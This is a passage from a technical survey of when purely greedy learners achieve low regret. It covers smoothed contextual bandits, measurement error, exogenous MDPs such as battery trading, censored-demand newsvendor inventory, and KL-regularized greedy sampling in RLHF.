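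They prove that regret in this example is linear over 10,000 rounds with some constant probability. The proof covers only the case where B's first estimate is 120 standard errors too high, so the probability it guarantees is extremely small and clearly much lower than the actual risk.

Normal noise has no upper limit, so a large enough fluctuation eventually makes the neglected arm look better, but the wait may be very long. In another example, where both arms have small weights, Kannan and colleagues find that the learner can stay on the worse arm for about $e^{1/(18\sigma^2)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds with σ = 0.1 and about $10^{241}$ with σ = 0.01.

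*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, concludes from this research that "worst-case contexts appear to be rare". The theorem supports only the narrower claim that small random perturbations remove the bad cases when weights are shared. Real contexts may lack this randomness. For example, a doctor who records nothing about the patients faces exactly the same context every time. With separate weights, the bad cases remain despite the perturbations unless the learner has enough warm-up data.

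The warm-up works through a *margin condition*:

$$\mathbb P\bigl[\beta^\top e> b+\alpha\|\beta\|\ \big|\ \beta^\top e\ge b\bigr]\ \ge\ \gamma\qquad\text{whenever } b\le r\,\|\beta\|.$$

The condition requires that when an arm is best, it is best by a margin of at least α at least a fraction γ of the time. Normal noise satisfies this with γ = 1/20 and α = σ²/r, or about 0.023 for σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. If the warm-up makes every prediction accurate to within half the margin, the learner picks each arm in at least a twentieth of the rounds in which that arm is best, apart from a few rounds with extreme noise. Each pick improves the arm's estimate. An arm that is seldom best gets little data, but the learner also seldom makes mistakes about it.

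With this warm-up, regret is of order $\sqrt{Tkd}/\sigma^2$ for $k$ arms, up to logarithms. But the size of the warm-up grows like $1/\sigma^{12}$ per arm, a factor of $10^{12}$ for σ = 0.1 and $10^{24}$ for σ = 0.01. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce it to $d/\sigma^4$. The margin condition helps only once the error in an arm's weights falls below about σ. After $n$ results, that error is of order $\sqrt d/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, so about $d/\sigma^4$ results are needed. For four weights, this is 40,000 results per arm with σ = 0.1 and 400 million with σ = 0.01.

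If the warm-up stays the same size for every $T$, the learner has a fixed small risk of failure. To keep expected regret sublinear, the warm-up has to grow with $T$, and Kannan and colleagues show that growth of order $\log T$ is enough.

### Simulating any other algorithm

A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ doesn't show whether another algorithm would do much better on the same problem. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) proves that none would, up to logarithmic factors, when arms share one set of weights. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter account and allows the noise to be correlated across arms.

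The weights θ come from a known prior, and the contexts come from a fixed distribution with normal noise added. The learner updates its estimate only after each batch of $Y$ rounds. If any other algorithm has average regret $R_0(T)$ over that prior, greedy regret is at most

$$Y\cdot R_0(T/Y)$$

plus a term that vanishes as $T$ grows. The batch length $Y$ has to be at least of order $1/\sigma^2$, times logarithmic factors. For a rival whose regret is proportional to $\sqrt T$, the greedy bound is $\sqrt Y$ times as large. The comparison holds separately for each prior and each distribution of contexts, so it also covers easy problems on which the best algorithm has very low regret.

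The proof shows that greedy data can be used to simulate the data another algorithm would have collected. Suppose that algorithm chooses a context $x$ halfway between two contexts the greedy learner has already seen. The average of the two observed rewards has mean $\theta^\top x$, as a reward from $x$ would. Its noise has half the usual variance, so adding independent noise with the other half gives a simulated reward that is statistically identical to a fresh one from $x$, without requiring knowledge of $\theta$.

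The same trick works for contexts far from anything the learner chose. On the website, a learner stuck near (1, −1) might have results from (1, −0.9) and (1, −1.1). The best design satisfies

$$(1,1)=10.5\,(1,-0.9)-9.5\,(1,-1.1),$$

so the same combination of the two rewards has the right mean. Its variance is about 200 times too large, but spreading the weights evenly over 201 such pairs brings it just below 1, and a little extra noise makes up the rest. In this way, 402 results from the wrong design can replace one result from the right one. Smaller differences between the contexts would require more pairs, which explains the factor $1/\sigma^2$ in the batch length.

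Each batch can therefore supply one reward for a simulated run of the rival. In each round of this run, the rival sees a set of contexts and makes its choice, and its reward is constructed from the next batch. After $t$ rounds, the greedy learner has at least as much information as the rival would after $t/Y$ rounds. A Bayesian learner with at least as much information that picks the highest expected reward does at least as well as the rival in the current round, on average over the prior. Each round of the rival's run corresponds to $Y$ greedy rounds, which gives the bound. The simulation is only part of the proof, so the learner never has to run it.

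A learner that uses least squares and doesn't know the prior does almost as well as a Bayesian learner if the prior is normal and not too concentrated. After $t$ rounds, its estimate typically differs from the Bayesian one by only about $1/t$, although both are about $1/\sqrt t$ from the truth. Over $T$ rounds, these differences add regret of order $\log T$, ignoring other factors.

"Almost dominates" refers to growth rates. For four weights, two arms and noise of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives a batch length of about 7 million rounds for a series of one million rounds. At these values, the guarantee is uninformative for series shorter than about ten million rounds.

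Raghavan and colleagues also prove that average regret is at most of order $T^{1/3}$ if each arm has its own independent noise, the number of arms is small and the prior is normal. Their proof is for LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear rewards, and the result extends to the greedy rule by the simulation argument. Independent normal noise also makes the contexts smooth enough for the theorem of Kim and Oh, which lowers the bound to a power of $\log T$ for every fixed θ.

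The improvement disappears if all arms get the same noise. Let the two arms' descriptions be (1, 0) and (0, 1) before the noise, and let θ be either (1 + δ, 1) or (1, 1 + δ). Shared noise changes both rewards equally, so the difference between them is always δ. When δ is near $1/\sqrt T$, the problem is as hard as the worst bandit problems without contexts, and regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, whether or not the learner explores.

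These results hold on average over a prior, so a greedy learner could still do badly for some unlikely values of θ. They also require the contexts to come from a fixed distribution, because the proof compares the greedy learner's later rounds with the rival's earlier ones. The older bound of Kannan and colleagues holds for every θ and against an adversary who reacts to the learner.

### Structured weights and later work

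Sivakumar and colleagues show that the greedy rule has a smaller regret bound when the weights are sparse. If only $s$ of $d$ weights differ from zero, the factor $\sqrt d$ in the bound becomes $\sqrt{s\log d}$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, this factor falls from about 32 to about 8. The method caps the total absolute value of the estimated weights at that of the true weights, so the learner has to know that total in advance. The same analysis covers other structures, such as a low-rank table of weights.

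*New Classes of the Greedy-Applicable Arm Feature Distributions* connects this work with fixed distributions of contexts. If the adversary only draws from a fixed list of descriptions before the noise is added, the resulting contexts follow one of the mixed distributions for which the paper proves that the greedy rule works. The paper leaves open whether its other distributions would suffice as noise against an adversary.

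Noise can also help learners that explore. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies recommendation systems that try to identify which users have the same tastes. UCB concentrates on options that look good, so it may collect too little varied data to tell the groups apart. Earlier guarantees assumed independent contexts that met restrictive conditions. Li and colleagues prove that when small random noise is added to contexts chosen by an adversary, existing algorithms need only minor changes to identify the groups.

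Less is known about rewards that aren't linear. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) covers piecewise linear rewards when contexts come from a smooth distribution, but assumes the rewards contain no noise. Its algorithm follows an approach by Foster and Rakhlin, not the plain greedy rule.

### Real variation or measurement error

All these theorems assume that the noise changes the rewards. But records also vary because people and instruments measure inaccurately.

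Suppose the website's design is always exactly (1, −1) but the owner's software records it with errors of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.4 whatever the software records. In a regression on the recorded numbers, their sum therefore has no effect on the reward, so the two estimated weights add up to zero. The estimates converge to almost exactly (0.2, −0.2), the false weights the learner started with. The learner would have discovered the mistake if the design itself had varied by the same amount.

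Statisticians call this effect *attenuation*. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, study it in bandit problems where the learner sees only an estimate of the true context. One example is Sense2Stop, a study of people trying to quit smoking, in which software uses sensor data to estimate whether a participant is stressed. If the errors in the context don't shrink over time, least squares generally converges to the wrong weights, and even UCB and Thompson sampling can fail to achieve sublinear regret.

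Records with errors can still reflect some of the real variation. If the website's features really vary by 0.1 and the records add errors of the same size, the estimated sum of the weights converges to about 0.4 instead of 0.8, which is right at the threshold where the best design starts to look better. With larger errors, the learner could stay with its current design.

It is often unclear which kind of noise a data set contains. A patient's blood pressure really changes from day to day. But if a treatment's effect depends on the long-run average, the daily changes act as measurement error, and the doctor learns nothing about that effect from them. A large spread in the recorded data therefore doesn't prove that the greedy rule is safe.

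Correcting for measurement error is harder for a greedy learner than for one that randomizes. The textbook correction subtracts the known variance of the errors from the spread of the data. Guo and colleagues show that this fails when the learner chooses actions using the inaccurate records, because the errors then differ systematically between cases that get different actions. Their method weights each observation by the inverse of the probability with which the learner chose that action, and achieves regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. This requires every action to have a positive probability in every case, but the greedy rule gives all but one action zero probability.

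## Feedback that does not depend on the action taken

A greedy learner doesn't need varied contexts if it can work out afterwards what every action would have earned. For example, a baker who knows how many loaves customers wanted can calculate the profit from baking any other number.

### Following the leader

When the learner sees every action's reward in every round, researchers call the greedy rule *follow the leader*. In each round, the learner takes the action with the highest average reward over all past rounds, including rounds in which it took a different action. Every round adds an observation to every action's average, so unlucky early rewards soon have little effect.

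In the two-arm trap, where the treatments cure 60 and 40 percent of patients, the greedy doctor loses at least 500 cures on average over 10,000 patients. Suppose the doctor could also see how each patient would have done on the other treatment, and the two results were independent. The doctor would then give the worse treatment to only 6.5 patients on average, however long the series lasted, and would lose an average of 1.3 cures in total.

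Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, give a bound for any number of actions $A$. The best action's average is correct in expectation, and the leader's average is at least as high. The leader's expected shortfall is therefore no larger than the amount by which its average overstates its true mean. After $k-1$ rounds, the largest overstatement among $A$ averages is, in expectation, at most

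$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log A}{k-1}},$$

where σ measures the noise. A σ of 0.5 covers any rewards between 0 and 1.

For $K$ rounds, Liang and colleagues state a total bound of $2\sigma\sqrt{(K-1)\log A}$, which is about 48 for 10 actions, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds. Their bounds for the individual rounds add up to $\sqrt2$ times as much, so their proof supports a total of about 68. Increasing the number of actions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies either figure by only 1.7. For a learner who sees only the chosen action's reward, the same increase makes the best possible worst-case guarantee about ten times as large.

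### Replaying one history under every policy

The same idea works when actions have lasting effects, as long as they don't affect the source of the uncertainty. Suppose someone uses a small battery to trade electricity. Buying now changes how much charge the battery has later, but it doesn't change the market price.

Liang and colleagues study problems of this kind, which they call *exogenous Markov decision processes*. The learner's own state $x_h$, such as the battery's charge, depends on the learner's actions $a_h$. The outside state $\xi_h$, such as the price, changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value. At each step $h$,

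$$x_{h+1}=f(x_h,a_h,\xi_{h+1}),\qquad r_h=r(x_h,a_h,\xi_h).$$

The learner knows the transition rule $f$ and the reward rule $r$, and sees every outside state. Only the probabilities of the outside changes are unknown.

Suppose the battery holds one unit, starts empty, and faces prices of 20, 50, 30 and 60. An owner who buys at 20 or less and sells at 60 or more earns 40. By replaying the same prices, the owner learns that limits of 30 and 50 would have earned 60, from two purchases and two sales, without having to try them. This problem has no decoys, because a model with the right probabilities for outside events also gives the right value for every policy.

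The owner could replay all past days under every policy and use the one with the highest average. But with three actions, five steps, five own states and five outside states, there are up to $3^{125}$ policies, or about $4\times10^{59}$. Liang and colleagues therefore analyse a faster method, *predict-then-optimize*. The learner counts past transitions between outside states and treats their frequencies as the true probabilities. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best policy under those probabilities.

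They prove that with high probability, regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most of order

$$H^2\,|\Xi|\,\sqrt K,$$

up to logarithms, where $|\Xi|$ is the number of outside states. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions or own states there are.

### A proof without optimism

The usual proofs for algorithms that explore rely on *optimism*. UCB methods inflate their estimates so that, with high probability, the estimated value of the chosen policy is at least the true value of the best one. Regret is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy, and the learner constantly collects data on that policy. This argument fails for a greedy learner, which doesn't inflate its estimates and may undervalue the best policy.

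Let $V$ be a policy's true value, $\hat V$ its estimated value, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the greedy learner's policy. Because the greedy learner picks the policy with the highest estimate, $\hat V(\pi^*)\le\hat V(\hat\pi)$, and therefore

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\bigl[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

Standard methods can limit the learner's error about its own policy, but not about the best policy. The best policy might often keep the battery full, while the learner has never filled it.

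Liang and colleagues solve this with a *counterfactual trajectory*, the path the best policy would have followed under the same outside events. The learner knows how the battery responds, so on this path it can be wrong only about the price probabilities. The learner's own path has the same prices, so it knows as much about those probabilities on one path as on the other.

If the current price has come up $C$ times before, the error in the estimated probabilities of the next price is of order $\sqrt{|\Xi|/C}$. Summing this over $K$ episodes gives a total error of order $|\Xi|\sqrt K$ for each step. Each error can affect the value of all the remaining steps, which accounts for the factor $H^2$.

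The constants are so large that, with five steps and five outside states, the proof's explicit bound at 95 percent confidence exceeds the largest possible regret until about 350,000 episodes. Liang and colleagues think a finer analysis could improve the dependence on $H$ and $|\Xi|$.

### Continuous states and simulations

A battery's charge can take any value between empty and full, so the learner can't list every state. For such problems, Liang and colleagues propose a method called LSVI-PE. It estimates what the battery is worth just after each trade, before the next price appears, at $N$ fixed *anchor* levels of charge. It then fits a linear function with $d$ weights for each price. Regret is at most of order

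$$\Bigl(\sqrt{N/\lambda_0}+\sqrt d\Bigr)\,|\Xi|\,H\sqrt K,$$

again up to logarithms, where $\lambda_0$ measures how well the anchors cover the features. With straight-line interpolation between evenly spaced anchors, $\lambda_0$ is 1 and $d$ equals $N$.

The theorem assumes that the true values are linear in the features and that the features change in a stable way from step to step. If the values are only approximately linear, the bound has an extra term proportional to $K$. An owner who uses too few anchors could therefore keep losing money no matter how many prices the records contain.

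In simulations with a battery of capacity 10, ten price levels and 100 episodes, the greedy method had lower regret than an optimistic version at horizons of 6, 8 and 10 steps. It also had lower regret over 200 episodes in problems two to four times as large. Predict-then-optimize beat its own optimistic version over 250 episodes in a problem with five own states, five outside states and three actions. These results are unsurprising, because optimism here distorts choices without producing extra information. The only other methods tested were greedy ones that used 20, 50 or 80 percent of the data.

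Operations researchers had used greedy methods for such problems long before this theory. As Liang and colleagues recount, Nascimento and Powell proved in 2009 that a greedy method converges in a problem where a firm buys assets ahead of need, and showed that it can outperform epsilon-greedy. Their proof relies on diminishing returns. If each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, the value of a unit at one stock level limits what it can be worth at others. The result guarantees only that the method eventually converges and doesn't limit the losses before then.

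### What the learner has to know

Replay works only if the learner knows the transition and reward rules. An owner who doesn't know how much energy a full battery leaks can't calculate from past prices what keeping it full would earn.

Liang and colleagues prove that if either the reward rule or the transition rule is unknown, greedy learners have linear regret on some problems. An ordinary bandit is a one-step problem with an unknown reward rule, so the two-arm trap is an example of the first case. For the second, they use two actions that lead to a good or a bad state with unknown probabilities. The learner knows what each state is worth but not which action reaches the good one more often, so it can keep choosing the worse action, as in the two-arm trap.

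Greedy learning requires known rules only in the worst case, although Liang and colleagues describe them as necessary. In Feldman's example, the doctor doesn't know which treatment has the higher cure rate, yet the greedy rule is still optimal. Liang and colleagues themselves cite several other special cases, including bandits with varied contexts.

The outside events must also not depend on the learner's actions. If a battery is so large that its purchases raise the price, replaying old prices overstates the profit from larger trades.

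### When a stockout hides demand

Inventory is a standard example of an exogenous problem, because a shop's order normally doesn't affect how many customers come. But Liang and colleagues assume that the shop sees all demand, and a shop that sells out often doesn't. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, give the example of a shop with 15 units in stock when customers want 20. The shop sells 15 and knows only that demand was at least 15. Statisticians call such demand *censored*. The shop can replay that day with a smaller order but not with a larger one, so its order determines how much it learns. (Limited stock can help a seller learn about prices, by making them vary, but here it hides information.)

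In the basic *newsvendor* model, goods spoil overnight, each leftover unit costs $h$, and each missed sale costs $p$. The best order meets all demand on a fraction $r=p/(h+p)$ of days. If an unsold loaf costs a baker 1 and a missed sale costs 3, the baker should bake enough to meet all demand on 75 percent of days.

In *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017) study a Bayesian baker who orders only for today. They prove that these myopic orders converge to the right quantity with probability one if the baker's prior is correct and demand can take any positive value rather than only whole numbers.

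The baker can tell from stockouts whether the order is wrong. Each day, the baker picks the quantity that, on current beliefs, has a 75 percent chance of being enough. Over time, the share of days with enough bread must then approach 75 percent. The baker's beliefs also settle, so the order approaches some fixed quantity, and only the right quantity is enough on exactly 75 percent of days. The baker may never learn how high demand can go, but doesn't need to know that to order the right amount. Besbes and colleagues later extended the result to goods that don't spoil.

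### How much myopic orders lose

An optimal baker usually orders somewhat more than a myopic one, to see more of the demand. Besbes and colleagues calculated the difference exactly for a common family of demand distributions with one unknown parameter. The myopic baker's extra cost was often less than one percent. It was substantial only when three conditions held at once: the baker was very unsure about the distribution, demand varied little from day to day, and the myopic order was likely to sell out.

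In this model, the baker's relative uncertainty about the parameter is $1/\sqrt a$, where $a$ is a starting value plus the number of days on which the baker had enough bread and so saw all the demand. Ignoring the starting value, a baker who has enough bread on 75 percent of days has an uncertainty of about 0.115 after 100 days, compared with 0.10 for a baker who saw all the demand every day. Even an optimal plan can't get below 0.10 in that time, so there is little to gain from ordering more.

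Failing to observe lost sales always raised costs significantly more than ordering myopically did. Besbes and colleagues conclude that a firm may gain more from recording lost sales than from calculating the optimal plan.

*Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) reports simulations in which Thompson sampling did better than myopic Bayesian ordering. This is compatible with the finding more favourable to myopic ordering, because the extra cost of myopic orders depends heavily on the conditions.

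### Goods that sell in ones and twos

Myopic ordering can fail when demand is a small whole number of units. Suppose either one or two customers want a particular cake each day, with equal probability, and the costs are the same as for bread. Stocking two cakes costs 0.5 a day on average, and stocking one costs 1.5. A shop that believes only one customer ever comes will stock one cake and sell it every day, as expected. This belief is a decoy that costs the shop an average of 1 a day forever.

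Besbes and Muharremoglu show that a shop with no prior can keep its worst-case regret below a constant if it sees all demand. If it sees only sales, that regret must grow like $\log T$, and the shop sometimes has to order more than its best estimate. If it also records whether it turned anyone away, regret again stays below a constant. The cake shop would then notice that it turned a customer away on half of all days.

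When demand is continuous, worst-case regret grows like $\log T$ whether or not the baker observes lost sales, and the baker doesn't need to explore deliberately. The baker can raise the order by three small steps after selling out and lower it by one after a day with leftovers. These changes balance when the baker sells out on a quarter of days. Loaves come in whole numbers, but this hardly matters for a baker who sells hundreds a day.

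### Old records and larger orders

A shop that can still change its orders can correct a wrong one, but old sales records alone may not show which order is best. If a shop has never stocked more than 15 units, its records look the same under any two demand distributions that agree below 15. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) describes work by Hssaine and Sinclair on cases where no amount of such data can identify the best order. According to *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), they also show that some regret is unavoidable in these cases.

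Starting with too much stock avoids this problem. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covers goods that keep from one period to the next. Its method assumes that demand is as high as the data plausibly allow, so stock starts too high and falls towards the right level. Early sales therefore reveal demand at every level that matters later. Over $K$ seasons of $T$ periods, with demand of at most $M$ per period, regret is of order $MT\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee slower growth, even when all demand is observed. The method explores deliberately, so the result doesn't show that a shop acting greedily on its current estimates would do as well.

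Han and colleagues recommend the opposite adjustment for a shop that has only old records. If stock was 15 on 90 days and 20 on 10 days, the shop has 100 observations about demand below 15 but only 10 about demand between 15 and 20. Their method assumes lower demand where data are scarce, which keeps orders closer to the levels the records cover.

A retailer may prefer to learn slowly if its supplier learns from the same sales. *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (Deligiannis, Scarsini and Venel, 2026) models a manufacturer who sets a new wholesale price each period after seeing the retailer's sales. In the paper's numerical examples, one more day of fully observed demand always helps the manufacturer but can help or hurt the retailer. Better information can let the manufacturer charge more later, so the retailer may have a reason to order less and reveal less of the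 demand. The manufacturer may cut the wholesale price to encourage larger orders, which reveal more.

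## Policies that are random for other reasons

A learner that sometimes acts at random gets results from every action, whatever the reason for the randomness. It may act at random because its goal rewards staying close to a random policy. Developers usually use such a goal when they train language models on human preferences, and several recent papers prove that learners with this kind of goal do well without deliberate exploration. These papers measure regret against the best policy for that goal, which is itself random, so low regret doesn't necessarily mean that the learner earns close to the highest possible reward.

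### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to adjust it so that people prefer its answers. In RLHF, the context is a prompt, the actions are the possible answers, and the model's *policy* π gives the probability of each answer.

Developers don't simply maximize the estimated reward. As Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, explain, this often produces a model that exploits errors in the estimate, gives less varied answers and makes things up. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before this stage. The value of a policy is then

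$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. A small η makes the penalty strong. The policy with the highest value is the *Gibbs policy*,

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}},$$

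which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The table shows it for a prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Mean reward | Reference policy | Gibbs policy, η = 1 | Gibbs policy, η = 5 | Gibbs policy, η = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3 | 60% | 53% | 23% | 0.03% |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 32% | 31% | 0.7% |
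| C | 0.8 | 10% | 15% | 46% | 99.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

C is the best answer, but at η = 5 the best policy gives it less than half the time. Always giving C would earn 0.8 and incur a penalty of 0.46, which leaves 0.34. The Gibbs policy earns 0.59 and incurs a penalty of 0.10, which leaves 0.49.

### Sampling from current estimates

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study *greedy sampling*, in which a learner treats its reward estimates as exact and draws answers from the Gibbs policy they imply. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees were optimistic, like UCB.

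The feedback consists of comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one. In the common *Bradley–Terry model*, a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}},$$

so people would prefer C to A 62 percent of the time. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and another from the reference policy. A person picks the better one, and the learner refits its estimates to all the comparisons so far.

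Wu and colleagues prove that regret, measured by the penalized value $J$, grows only as $\log T$, mainly because the probability of each answer stays above a fixed minimum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and the sum in the denominator both lie between 1 and $e^\eta$. Whatever rewards the learner estimates, it therefore gives each answer between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. At η = 1, answer C always has a probability of at least 3.7 percent. Because the learner keeps getting evidence about every answer, a decoy would have to predict all their rewards correctly, and then it could not be wrong about which answer is best.

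The result also covers preferences that no set of rewards can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The learner then looks for a policy that does well against any rival policy, after a penalty is applied to each. This policy also has the Gibbs form. The previous guarantee for this problem relied on optimism and implied regret of order $\sqrt T$.

In simulations with six actions and η = 1, regret grew at similar rates under greedy sampling and optimistic methods. It was slightly higher under greedy sampling, which is consistent with the larger constants in that method's bound.

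The set-up also helps the learner because half of all the answers come from the reference policy regardless of the learner's beliefs, and the regret counts only the other half. If users had to read both answers, the reference answers would cause a loss that the theorem does not include.

### What a weaker penalty does to the bound

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a simpler proof and a sharper bound. In its basic version, the learner sees the reward of one answer per round and fits its estimates by least squares.

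The first step is to show that the regret in a round is at most η times the expected squared error of the estimated rewards, where the expectation is taken under a Gibbs policy that lies between the learner's and the best one. The error is squared because the penalized value is flat near its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the learner from the best action to another, and the loss can be as large as the error.

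In the second step, least squares ensures that the estimates' expected squared errors on the learner's answers from all past rounds add up to at most a constant times $\log(NT/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Any two Gibbs policies give the same answer probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. The error that matters in round $t$ is therefore at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the average past error, which is of order $\log(NT/\delta)/t$.

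The last step adds up $1/t$ over all rounds, which gives a factor of $\log T$. Total regret is at most of order

$$\eta\, e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The factor $e^{2\eta}$ is about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5. Even at η = 1, with five candidate functions and 95 percent confidence, the explicit bound in the proof exceeds the largest possible regret until about 300,000 rounds. For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce a factor of $e^{9\eta}$ in the proof by Wu and colleagues to $e^{3\eta}$, or from about 8,100 to 20 at η = 1.

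The two-arm trap shows why a weak penalty (a large η) is a problem. After the unlucky start, the doctor estimates 0 for A, the better treatment, and about 0.4 for B, then samples from a Gibbs policy whose reference is a fair coin. At η = 5, the doctor still gives A to 12 percent of patients and soon discovers the mistake. At η = 20, only one patient in 3,000 gets A, and the doctor loses about 600 units of penalized value before trying it again. At η = 50, one patient in 485 million gets A. In this setting, at least some of the exponential growth in the bound reflects actual losses.

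Optimistic methods avoid the exponential factor. The bound for an optimistic version of Gibbs sampling replaces $e^{2\eta}\log T$ with the *eluder dimension*, which measures how often a new case can distinguish reward functions that agree on all earlier cases. Over 5,000 rounds, ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound if the eluder dimension is above a threshold of about 63 at η = 1 and about 190,000 at η = 5. Greedy sampling is therefore attractive when the penalty is strong and the set of possible reward functions is complicated.

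Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation, because comparing upper bounds doesn't establish which method does better. It had three contexts, three actions and five candidate functions, with η ranging from 0.5 to 2,000. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of η, while the optimistic method did better at large ones.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, derive lower bounds on regret with $K$ unrelated arms. When η is below about $\sqrt{T/K}$, no method can guarantee regret below order $\eta K\log T$, up to a correction inside the logarithm. When η is larger, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary bandit. With four arms and a million rounds, the change comes at η of about 500. An optimistic method comes close to both bounds, so the problem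 itself does not force regret to grow exponentially with η.

Lee and colleagues show that any *strongly convex* penalty gives the fast rate, not just the KL divergence. A strongly convex penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Their bound for greedy sampling also has no factor that is exponential in η. But some of these penalties allow policies that never give certain answers, so the penalty alone can't guarantee varied data. They therefore draw the second answer in each comparison from an exploration policy that covers every direction in the data.

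### What the regret leaves out

The best penalized policy is random, so a learner that follows it gives worse answers without adding to its penalized regret. The table below compares two policies over 10,000 prompts, using the three answers at η = 5.

| Policy | Penalized regret | Ordinary regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample from the best Gibbs policy | 0 | about 2,070 |
| Always give C | about 1,540 | 0 |

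Greedy sampling with a fixed η has linear regret by the ordinary measure, even after it has learned every reward perfectly. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that a method with logarithmic penalized regret may not do well by the ordinary measure. A learner that always gave the best answer would have linear regret by the penalized measure.

Greedy sampling therefore needs no exploration when decision-makers really want to stay close to the reference policy. They would accept the same randomness even if they knew the rewards, so they give up nothing to get the information it provides. Someone who cares only about the reward gets that information by accepting worse answers, as an epsilon-greedy learner with a fixed ε does.

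A good answer may also be too rare for a learner to find through this randomness. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with a reward of 1 once in a million times, and every other answer has a reward of 0. At η = 5, the best penalized policy gives the good answer only about once in 6,700 times, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. At η = 20, the best penalized policy gives it 99.8 percent of the time. But a learner that has never seen the answer, and can't infer its quality from other answers, needs about a million attempts to find it, and loses about 0.31 units of penalized value per round until it does.

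*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for online direct preference optimization, a widely used training method. When the model samples only from its own policy and the reference policy covers good answers poorly, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with η. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes the same criticism of iterative training methods that rely on the model's own randomness, like those behind the Claude and LLaMA models.

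The proposed remedy is a form of optimism. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a learner that prefers reward functions that fit the data and also assign a high value to their own best policy. This raises the estimates for uncertain answers, so the model tries them more often. The results in these papers are compatible with the logarithmic bounds, which also contain a factor that grows exponentially with η.

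### Whether this counts as greedy

Greedy sampling is greedy if the action is defined as a whole policy. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated penalized value and does nothing specifically to improve its later estimates. It sometimes gives answers that look worse because the objective rewards variety, so any exploration that results is incidental.

The same formula can also serve as a deliberate exploration scheme. With a uniform reference policy, it becomes the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta\hat r(a)}$, where $\hat r(a)$ is the action's estimated reward. Li and colleagues include this rule among the explicit exploration methods they compare with RIE-Greedy. A designer who adds the penalty or chooses η to get varied data has decided how much to explore, as with optimistic starting values.

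Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, accepts the name "greedy" but proposes a different measure of success. *Temperature-zero regret* is the difference in true reward between the best answer and the answer with the highest estimated reward. It suits developers who will use the finished reward model to pick the best of several answers.

Kang proves that expected temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long training lasts. The proof assumes that, under every reward function the learner considers possible, the best answer to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Sampling keeps providing evidence about every answer, so the chance of ranking a wrong answer first falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The sum of these chances is finite, as it is for the doctor who sees how both treatments would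 have worked.

In Kang's simulations with six answers and η of 1, 2 or 3, regret at temperature zero was close to zero well before round 100. The problem was favourable, because Kang searched through randomly generated problems for one with a clear best answer in every context and used the 47th.

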